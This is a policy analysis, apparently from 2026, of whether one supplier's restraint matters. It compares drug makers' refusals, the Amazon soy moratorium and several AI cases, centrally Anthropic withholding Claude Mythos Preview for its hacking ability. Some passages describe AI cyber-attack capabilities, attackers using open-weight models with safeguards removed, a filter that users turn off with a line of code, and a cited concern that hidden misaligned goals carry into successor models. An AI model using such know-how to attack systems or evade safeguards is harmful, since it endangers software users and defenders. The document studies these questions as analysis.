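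The next substitute came from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection* records that South Dakota used pentobarbital from one of them in October 2012. Within about a year, six states had done the same or announced plans to, while Florida had switched to the sedative midazolam, according to ABA Journal's *States keep mum on where lethal injection drugs are made*. Within two years of Hospira's exit, states had found two replacements for its drug, and they found a third a year later.

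The replacement drugs were often worse for the prisoner. In January 2014 Ohio could not get pentobarbital and used midazolam with a painkiller instead. The Portland Press Herald reported that the prisoner, Dennis McGuire, snorted and gasped and took 26 minutes to die. WNYC's *Botched Lethal Injection Executions Reignite Death Penalty Debate* (2015) counted four executions that went badly in 2014 as states tried new formulas.

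Executions also fell. WNYC reports 35 executions in 2014, the lowest number in two decades, and Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* reports that only six states carried out any in 2015. It is hard to say how much of this decline the drug makers caused, because every death-penalty state faced the same shortage, leaving no comparison group. Executions had been declining since 1999, long before Hospira stopped. Some later pauses also had other causes. In Florida, for example, executions were on hold in 2016 because the Supreme Court had struck down the state's rules for imposing death sentences.

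The refusals affected states differently. The Marshall Project's *How the Drug Shortage Has Slowed the Death Penalty Treadmill* (2016) found that Texas, Missouri and Georgia were using pentobarbital, while Virginia, Arizona and Arkansas had drugs that were about to expire. For a state with a willing pharmacy, the refusals did little more than change the supplier. A state without one might have to wait for years or change its law to allow another method. Several considered firing squads, gas chambers and electric chairs, which don't depend on drug companies.

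The states buying these drugs were as determined as any attacker, and they had public money to spend. They struggled partly because so few companies made the drugs, and partly because they were easy to identify, so a manufacturer could tell its distributors not to sell to prisons. They also had to obey the courts, one of which barred them from buying drugs from foreign laboratories that American regulators had not approved. Many states responded by keeping their suppliers' names secret, which made it harder to pressure those pharmacies into refusing to sell.

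### Brazilian soy

In 2006, the main companies that trade soybeans from the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared forest. They later set the cutoff for clearing at July 2008. A Greenpeace campaign had brought large buyers, especially in Europe, close to a boycott (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026, *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon*). The Amazon soy moratorium was an agreement among competitors, not unilateral restraint, but it shows how much depends on the number of buyers who take part.

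The companies that signed bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of new soy fields directly replaced forest before the agreement, and almost none did afterward. The paper estimates that deforestation in areas at risk from soy was 35 percent, or 1.8 million hectares, lower over the first ten years than it would have been without the agreement. WWF-Switzerland funded the research, and WWF's Brazilian branch was in the group that ran the moratorium, so the authors have a stake in the findings, but they published their data and code.

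Some of the clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado, a large savanna that the moratorium did not cover. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence of this but still call the agreement the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted. If half of the 1.8 million hectares of clearing had moved, 900,000 hectares would still have been saved. Whether that means half the harm was avoided depends on how one values savanna against rainforest. The same companies could also keep buying from places outside the agreement. *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation* (Ojeda, 2026) traces sales to these four large traders from a farmer whom inspectors had cited for clearing 1,800 hectares in Piauí, a state outside the Amazon forest. This single case doesn't show how common such sales are.

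A trader acting alone would probably have achieved much less. If a company that buys a tenth of the crop refuses soy from new clearings, farmers can still sell it to the other nine-tenths of the market. Rausch and colleagues expect individual pledges to split the market, with soy from old fields going to the companies that made pledges and soy from new clearings going to everyone else. Total clearing might then hardly change, even if those companies all kept their promises. They have similar doubts about the Green Grains Protocol, which Brazil's federal prosecutors run to reduce illegal sourcing of soy. Each company monitors its own suppliers and auditors check only a sample of purchases, so the checking may be uneven and leave gaps. These are forecasts, not measurements of what single-company pledges have done.

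The moratorium also had an advantage that few bans have, because farmers had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cutoff. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled without much new clearing. Rausch and colleagues compared the prices farmers received with those in nearby regions outside the agreement and found no consistent difference. Customers still got their soy, so they had little reason to look for another seller.

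Even so, the agreement did not last. Valor International reported that Mato Grosso, Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed laws that take tax breaks away from companies that hold their suppliers to stricter standards than the law requires. Meanwhile, Brazil's antitrust agency was investigating the traders as a possible cartel. According to Chandrasekhar (2026) in *Sustainable soy*, the companies faced both threats because they had acted together. The traders' association and its member companies withdrew in January 2026.

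On August 12 the Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was constitutional but also upheld the states' tax laws, according to Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported that the antitrust agency then closed its investigation. The traders' association said the ruling was unlikely to revive the agreement. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the agreement's end will lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million.

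### From shops and pills to software

Smokers who had bought cigarettes only at CVS had to get used to another shop, and this led about one in ten of their households to stop buying cigarettes for at least six months. People who use AI models through a marketplace such as OpenRouter can switch to another model in seconds. A lab that refuses something its rivals offer should therefore expect to stop an even smaller share of people than CVS did. It should expect almost no effect on users who already have accounts with several suppliers, since smokers who also shopped elsewhere kept buying cigarettes as before.

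Choosing a different model may be quicker than getting it to work. An attacker who has learned how to phrase requests so that one model answers them may have to start again with the next, and tools built around one model may not work well with another. Someone who moves to an open-weight model must own or rent suitable hardware. Nobody knows how many attackers these obstacles deter.

The soy figures are a poor guide to how many AI firms must take part. When companies that buy 90 percent of a crop refuse some of it, the remaining buyers may lack the storage, ships or customers to take everything that was refused. Software has no such limits, so nine labs out of ten could hold back and leave attackers no worse off if the tenth was willing to sell an equally good model.

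The replacement can also be a different kind of product. Purdue faced no competitor selling the old OxyContin, but its customers went to heroin dealers. An attacker whom every leading lab refuses might use a weaker model with its safeguards removed, or pay a human hacker. Evans and colleagues compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where heroin was easiest to get, which suggests checking what substitutes are already available before restricting a product. But addiction made those users unusually persistent, and a fraudster looking for easy money may give up once fraud becomes harder.

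The design of the CVS and OxyContin studies might apply to AI better than their results do. Both studies examined a change that happened everywhere at once and compared places by how exposed they had been to it. When a lab restricts a model, researchers could similarly compare attacks in countries or industries where criminals had relied heavily on that model with attacks where they had not. They would need misuse records broken down by country or industry, which only the labs could supply.

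Switching quickly helps an attacker only if an alternative exists. In 2011, after Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, American prisons could not buy new supplies from any American manufacturer. A lab whose model is well ahead of every other is in Hospira's position until a rival catches up. After that, its position is weaker than Hospira's was, because the prisons had to replace their drugs when they expired, but a downloaded model keeps working for as long as its user has a computer to run it on.

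## What did Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

In April 2026, Anthropic was in the same position as Hospira. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at attacking software than anything its rivals sold, and nobody could use it without Anthropic's permission. The benefit of restricting access depends on how long that lead lasted and how much software defenders repaired in the meantime.

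### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic's staff began using a first version of the model on February 24, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay criticising the delay. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to defenders. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

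Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. It expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to developers who would take less care with them, and it wanted defenders to fix the worst flaws before that happened. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to sell other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

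OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on April 23, and let developers build it into their products from the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). On May 22 Anthropic published its first results from Glasswing. Anthropic later admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, went only to approved users. Axios noted that Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were good enough.

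Later in June, after the general release, the US government restricted both models to American citizens and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. By September 1 its successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale, but Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

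Anthropic therefore never put the model's full hacking capability on general sale. Ordinary customers waited nine weeks for its other capabilities. An attacker who couldn't get past Fable's filters had to wait until another company offered a model that was as good at hacking, and that wait is the lead time that matters here.

### Did GPT-5.5 end the lead after 16 days?

On May 13, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available and that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found it comparable to Mythos.

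AISI tests models on simulated company networks. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later also succeeded in 3 of 10.

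But AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview from an earlier stage of training than the one Glasswing partners received on April 7. The later version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which neither GPT-5.5 nor the early version had completed.

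Ten attempts is a small sample. Two models that each had a 45 percent chance of finishing would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, combining about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. It found a second reason why the two models had looked level. Both scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, so the better model's advantage only showed up on newer, harder ones.

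Epoch AI drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025 and estimated when it would reach each model's score. By this measure, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is quite uncertain.

Rivals could take more or less than 7 months to catch up with a model that is 7 months ahead of trend, because the trend is an average pace of progress and no particular rival has to follow it. Mythos Preview was where the trend line would be in early November, and GPT-5.5 was where it would be in late July. If OpenAI had improved at exactly the trend's pace after April 23, it would have caught up about three and a half months later, in early August. At that pace, a company that was only on the trend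 line in April would have needed until November. Either company could also have made a sudden jump, as Anthropic just had.

OpenAI seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview by about August. On June 22 it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, which then scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of a known flaw in it. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the test's ceiling, so a two-point lead means little. ExploitBench is more informative because it tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. By mid-August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.5 percent on it, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Mythos 5 is modestly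 stronger than Mythos Preview, so by then OpenAI had roughly matched the model that Anthropic withheld in April.

Mythos Preview's lead may have been much shorter in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview made about 11 finds for every miss (a success rate of roughly 92 percent), compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5 (88 percent). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that, in XBOW's tests, giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A user with enough time and money might therefore have found a substitute on April 23.

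These comparisons measure what a model can do when it complies with requests. OpenAI's models have safeguards too, so an attacker with an ordinary account might not get the performance testers saw.

### How soon did downloadable models catch up?

Open-weight models matter more to an attacker, who can remove their safeguards and run them unobserved. The leading one in June 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long network simulations, which put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

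In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with its weights due to follow by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20.

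Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. In the company's own tests in August, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 percent, more than double GLM-5.2's score but far below Mythos 5's 78.0 percent. Mythos 5 is only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was probably still behind the withheld model at exploiting flaws.

Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3's weights immediately. At first it gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By September, though, almost anyone with some savings could run a version called GLM 5.3-flash day and night, according to jyn's *a year to fix security*.

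In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 7 months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the estimate puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before the April version of Mythos Preview. By that measure, an attacker who wanted a downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview had to wait more than six months after April 7. By CyberGym scores alone, the wait was about four months.

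Judging by test scores, Claude Mythos Preview seems to have been four to six months ahead of downloadable models, with a shorter lead over OpenAI's models on some tasks.

### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

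Firefox is a good example of how a head start can be used, because repairs followed the discoveries. There is no public count of repairs for most partners, but there are some indirect signs of them. A release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The results for open-source software are easier to follow, because Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and published the totals. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By May, outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were both real and serious. Anthropic therefore expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 to be confirmed as real and serious.

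Repairs came far more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers who look after each project, and they had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details, and most of that time remained. Some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Many were overwhelmed, often by worthless AI-written reports from other people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

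There is no later count of the same 530 flaws, but there are two counts of flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on November 2. These totals include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
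|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. The 90-day period can no longer explain most of the delay. Even if all 629 repairs were to flaws from the May group of 1,596, about 60 percent of that group would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic may miss unannounced repairs and later removed some reports as duplicates. More than half of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some of the reported flaws may be false alarms.

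When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were probably still there for an attacker to find.

### Would defenders have found these flaws anyway?

Perhaps the most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which four were false alarms and one was a real flaw of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems than the earlier tools had, or more advanced ones.

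The curl case suggests that older models could have found many of the flaws credited to Mythos Preview. But curl is only one project, and it was an unusually hard test because other tools had already checked its code. The start-up AISLE made the related claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic chose to showcase.

Besides a better model, more spending could explain the rise in published flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort called Daybreak. An organisation that suddenly spends much more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any capable model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*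 attributes Mozilla's own surge both to more capable models and to big improvements in how its engineers used them.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is uncertain. The model also raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both help when there are too few people to check the reports.

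Even if Mythos Preview found every one of these flaws and no other model could have, the discoveries resulted from the programme, not from withholding the model from the public. Anthropic could have released the model to everybody and still given defenders $100 million of free use. The restriction gave partners time to make repairs before attackers had the same tool. That time was more useful to Mozilla, which repaired its flaws quickly, than to an open-source project with one overworked volunteer.

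### Can outsiders check the figures?

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. A reader replied that he could hardly be sure of that without the missing data.

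In June the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's public list of flaws. Anthropic had said that 88 flaws had official identifiers or advisories, but the list showed only 27 repaired flaws and hadn't grown in nearly three weeks. It also left out the only flaw with an official identifier that VulnCheck could find in Anthropic's original account. By November the list included that flaw and many others.

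Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers. It follows the convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each report, a short code computed from the full text that would change if even one word did. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic held earlier.

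This is a good check against rewriting reports afterwards, but it leaves gaps. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each report contains, including the project, the flaw's location and severity, and how to reproduce it. The list doesn't include which model found the flaw, so the hash can't show that Mythos Preview found it. The public list also covers only open-source software, so for the partners' 10,000 serious flaws, outsiders have to rely on what each partner chooses to publish. The general surge is visible in public records, as Epoch AI's count shows, so the doubts are mainly about its size and cause.

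### Attacks that did not happen

None of these figures is a count of prevented attacks. Anthropic describes one incident in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This shows that using the model helped a defender, but not how much withholding it hindered criminals.

GPT-5.5 went on general sale in April without causing a catastrophe. Sceptics suggest that Mythos Preview might have been just as harmless, but GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence for this because that model was worse at writing exploits and had its own safeguards. Epoch AI thinks that if everyone could use Mythos Preview's skills, defenders would probably have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

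AISI's tests don't show how large the increase would be. Its simulated networks have no security staff defending them, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The restriction may therefore have protected small companies more than banks. But small companies are easier to attack with weaker models, so criminals had less need of Mythos Preview to attack them.

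Attackers had other tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Nobody has measured how much more damage such attackers would have done with Mythos Preview, so nobody knows what the restriction prevented.

### The case for releasing it sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. Its main concern is that staff use the new model during the delay to help build the next one, so any hidden fault in the model's goals could carry over into its successors. If the company checks for danger only before a public release, the check may come too late, because the faulty model has already helped build its successor.

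A delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Independent researchers can't study the strongest model, politicians don't see what it can do, and only a small group of people can use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a limited release like Glasswing a poor substitute, because most of the benefits come from use by the general public. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows down development and internal use, neither of which Anthropic did with Mythos.

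The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, but argues that the longer-term effect is unclear because society may cope better with a series of small steps than with one big jump. It also concedes that a public release helps rivals speed up their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. It accepts that delaying one release might be a first step towards slowing development altogether.

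Much of the disagreement is about which harm to prevent. The essay's conclusion about Mythos depends on the view that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Someone could agree with that and still favour a delay of a few months to protect hospitals and schools from a wave of ordinary cybercrime.

Small defenders have a more immediate complaint. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it presented the model as a challenge to the restricted access around Mythos, Baptista and Chen reported. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The company was promoting its own product, but Anthropic's figures offer some support for its argument. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers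 had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The comparison is a little unfair because, as Anthropic points out, a business can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Still, when repairs are the bottleneck, releasing a weaker model widely may do more good than giving a few users a stronger one.

Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos, and that releasing one without them would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Defenders outside Glasswing could already find many flaws with generally available models, and Anthropic was giving some of these defenders the tools its partners had developed. Logan Graham, who leads the security testing around Glasswing, said the point was to prepare for many such models, and predicted that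 Mythos would look "quite dumb" within a year.

Fable 5 addressed part of the complaint by giving the public most of the model's other abilities. It helped small security teams less, because their legitimate questions could trigger the same filters as an attacker's. Since October 6, these teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of less restricted access, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

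## What happened in other cases where one AI developer held back?

AI companies had held products back several times before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The best-known cases involve a text generator, image generators, facial recognition for the police and software for the military. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot also showed restraint, weakening a model's hacking skills before letting anyone download it. In each case, the facts that matter are who else could supply the product, how soon somebody did, and what harm followed.

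### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing emails, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5.

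OpenAI had explained the design in a paper and gathered the training text from public web pages, so other groups could build their own versions. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online that had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. The lead time was therefore just over six months. OpenAI released its own full model eleven weeks after the copy.

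Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, could have ended the wait sooner. He said in June that he would publish his copy of the model, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He came to think that publishing it would make it harder for labs to hold back something more dangerous later. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

In a November 2019 report, Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a released version to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a government website, where they made up more than half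 of all the comments. He later withdrew them.

OpenAI could easily have missed misuse, because people don't report fake comments they believe are real. Still, the full model has been public for seven years, and nobody has traced a major disinformation campaign to it. Releasing it without the six-month delay would probably have caused little harm.

### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI was also cautious with DALL-E 2, an image generator it announced in April 2022. It removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, blocked many prompts and admitted users slowly from a waiting list. Google announced a similar system, Imagen, in May and did not release it to the public.

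On August 22, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the London start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Stability AI's chief executive said the computing cost about $600,000. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could turn it off by changing a line or two of code. Five weeks after the release, OpenAI dropped its waiting list but kept its filters.

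The evidence of harm is much stronger than for GPT-2. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the roughly 11,000 that looked most likely to be criminal and found that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders preferred open models that they could run and retrain on their own computers.

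OpenAI's filters kept DALL-E 2 out of this trade even after it opened to everybody, but from August 2022 people who wanted such images could use Stability AI's model, which had no working limits. In the replacement formula, both r and k were high. This doesn't mean OpenAI's caution caused the harm, since Stability AI would probably have released its model anyway.

Stability AI then tried to hold back too. In November 2022 it trained version 2.0 on data with most of the adult images removed. Users complained, and many stayed with version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier. In August 2024 Runway, which had published version 1.5, took it off its main download page, but copies were already all over the internet.

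### Police facial recognition

Three large companies pulled back from police facial recognition in one week in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

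None of the three was a major supplier. Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to American police departments, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Most forces bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus. Others used Clearview AI, a start-up that claimed more than 600 law-enforcement customers when the *New York Times* wrote about it in January 2020. Because police could already buy from these companies, the lead time was zero.

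Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded to the withdrawals by saying his company would carry on. In March 2023 he told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million Clearview searches. Clearview's database had grown from 3 billion photos to 30 billion in about three years.

Clearview may also do more harm per search than Rekognition did, at least to privacy. Rekognition compared a face with photos the customer supplied, which in Washington County meant about 300,000 mugshots. Clearview compares faces with pictures copied from social media and other websites, so a search can identify people who have never had contact with the police.

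False facial recognition matches have put innocent people in jail. In late 2022 Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail after Louisiana investigators relied on a Clearview match to tie him to thefts in their state, which he said he had never visited. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, some of which happened before the three companies pulled back. The arrests after 2020 show that the harm continued, but we can't tell from them how many more there would have been if Amazon had kept selling to the police.

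### Military contracts

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers. The Intercept reported that Anduril, a defence start-up, was working on Maven by the time Google's contract ended. Palantir took over a large part of the programme, and Microsoft and Amazon also won work on it. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven.

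Bloomberg reported that American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. People disagree about whether this counts as harm, because supporters argue that identifying targets more accurately spares civilians. No public data settles the question. Google's exit seems to have changed little except who did the work. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

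Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was narrower. It was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon, but its contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept this term, and on February 26 it refused.

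Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement late on February 27. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract set these limits largely by citing existing laws and policies. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance.

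The Pentagon therefore had a new supplier within about a day, but it is less clear whether it had one for the two uses that Anthropic refused. If OpenAI's limits hold, the Pentagon would have to turn to xAI or another supplier for those uses. But if the limits only restate the law, they don't block anything the law allows, and they could weaken when the law changes. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either purpose since Anthropic refused, though such work would presumably be secret.

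Signing a contract was also quicker than replacing Anthropic's products. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove them as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest.

Hegseth had by then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and tampering. Two such designations, made under different laws, have been challenged in court. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another provider but not to punish Anthropic for its refusal.

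On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the legal definition depends only on what the company does. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed three major rulings in the government's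 favour since 2018. The designation stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, pointed out that under the ruling, Anthropic's replacement must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. When a customer can punish one supplier for refusing, the next supplier is less likely to refuse, which raises the replacement rate.

### Moonshot's data removal

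Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. Because nobody can take back published weights, any restraint had to come before the release, and Moonshot applied it to the training data.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the two sources Moonshot identified: security material mixed into the general training data, and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

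Moonshot compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained on unfiltered data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by the model. With three attempts per task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

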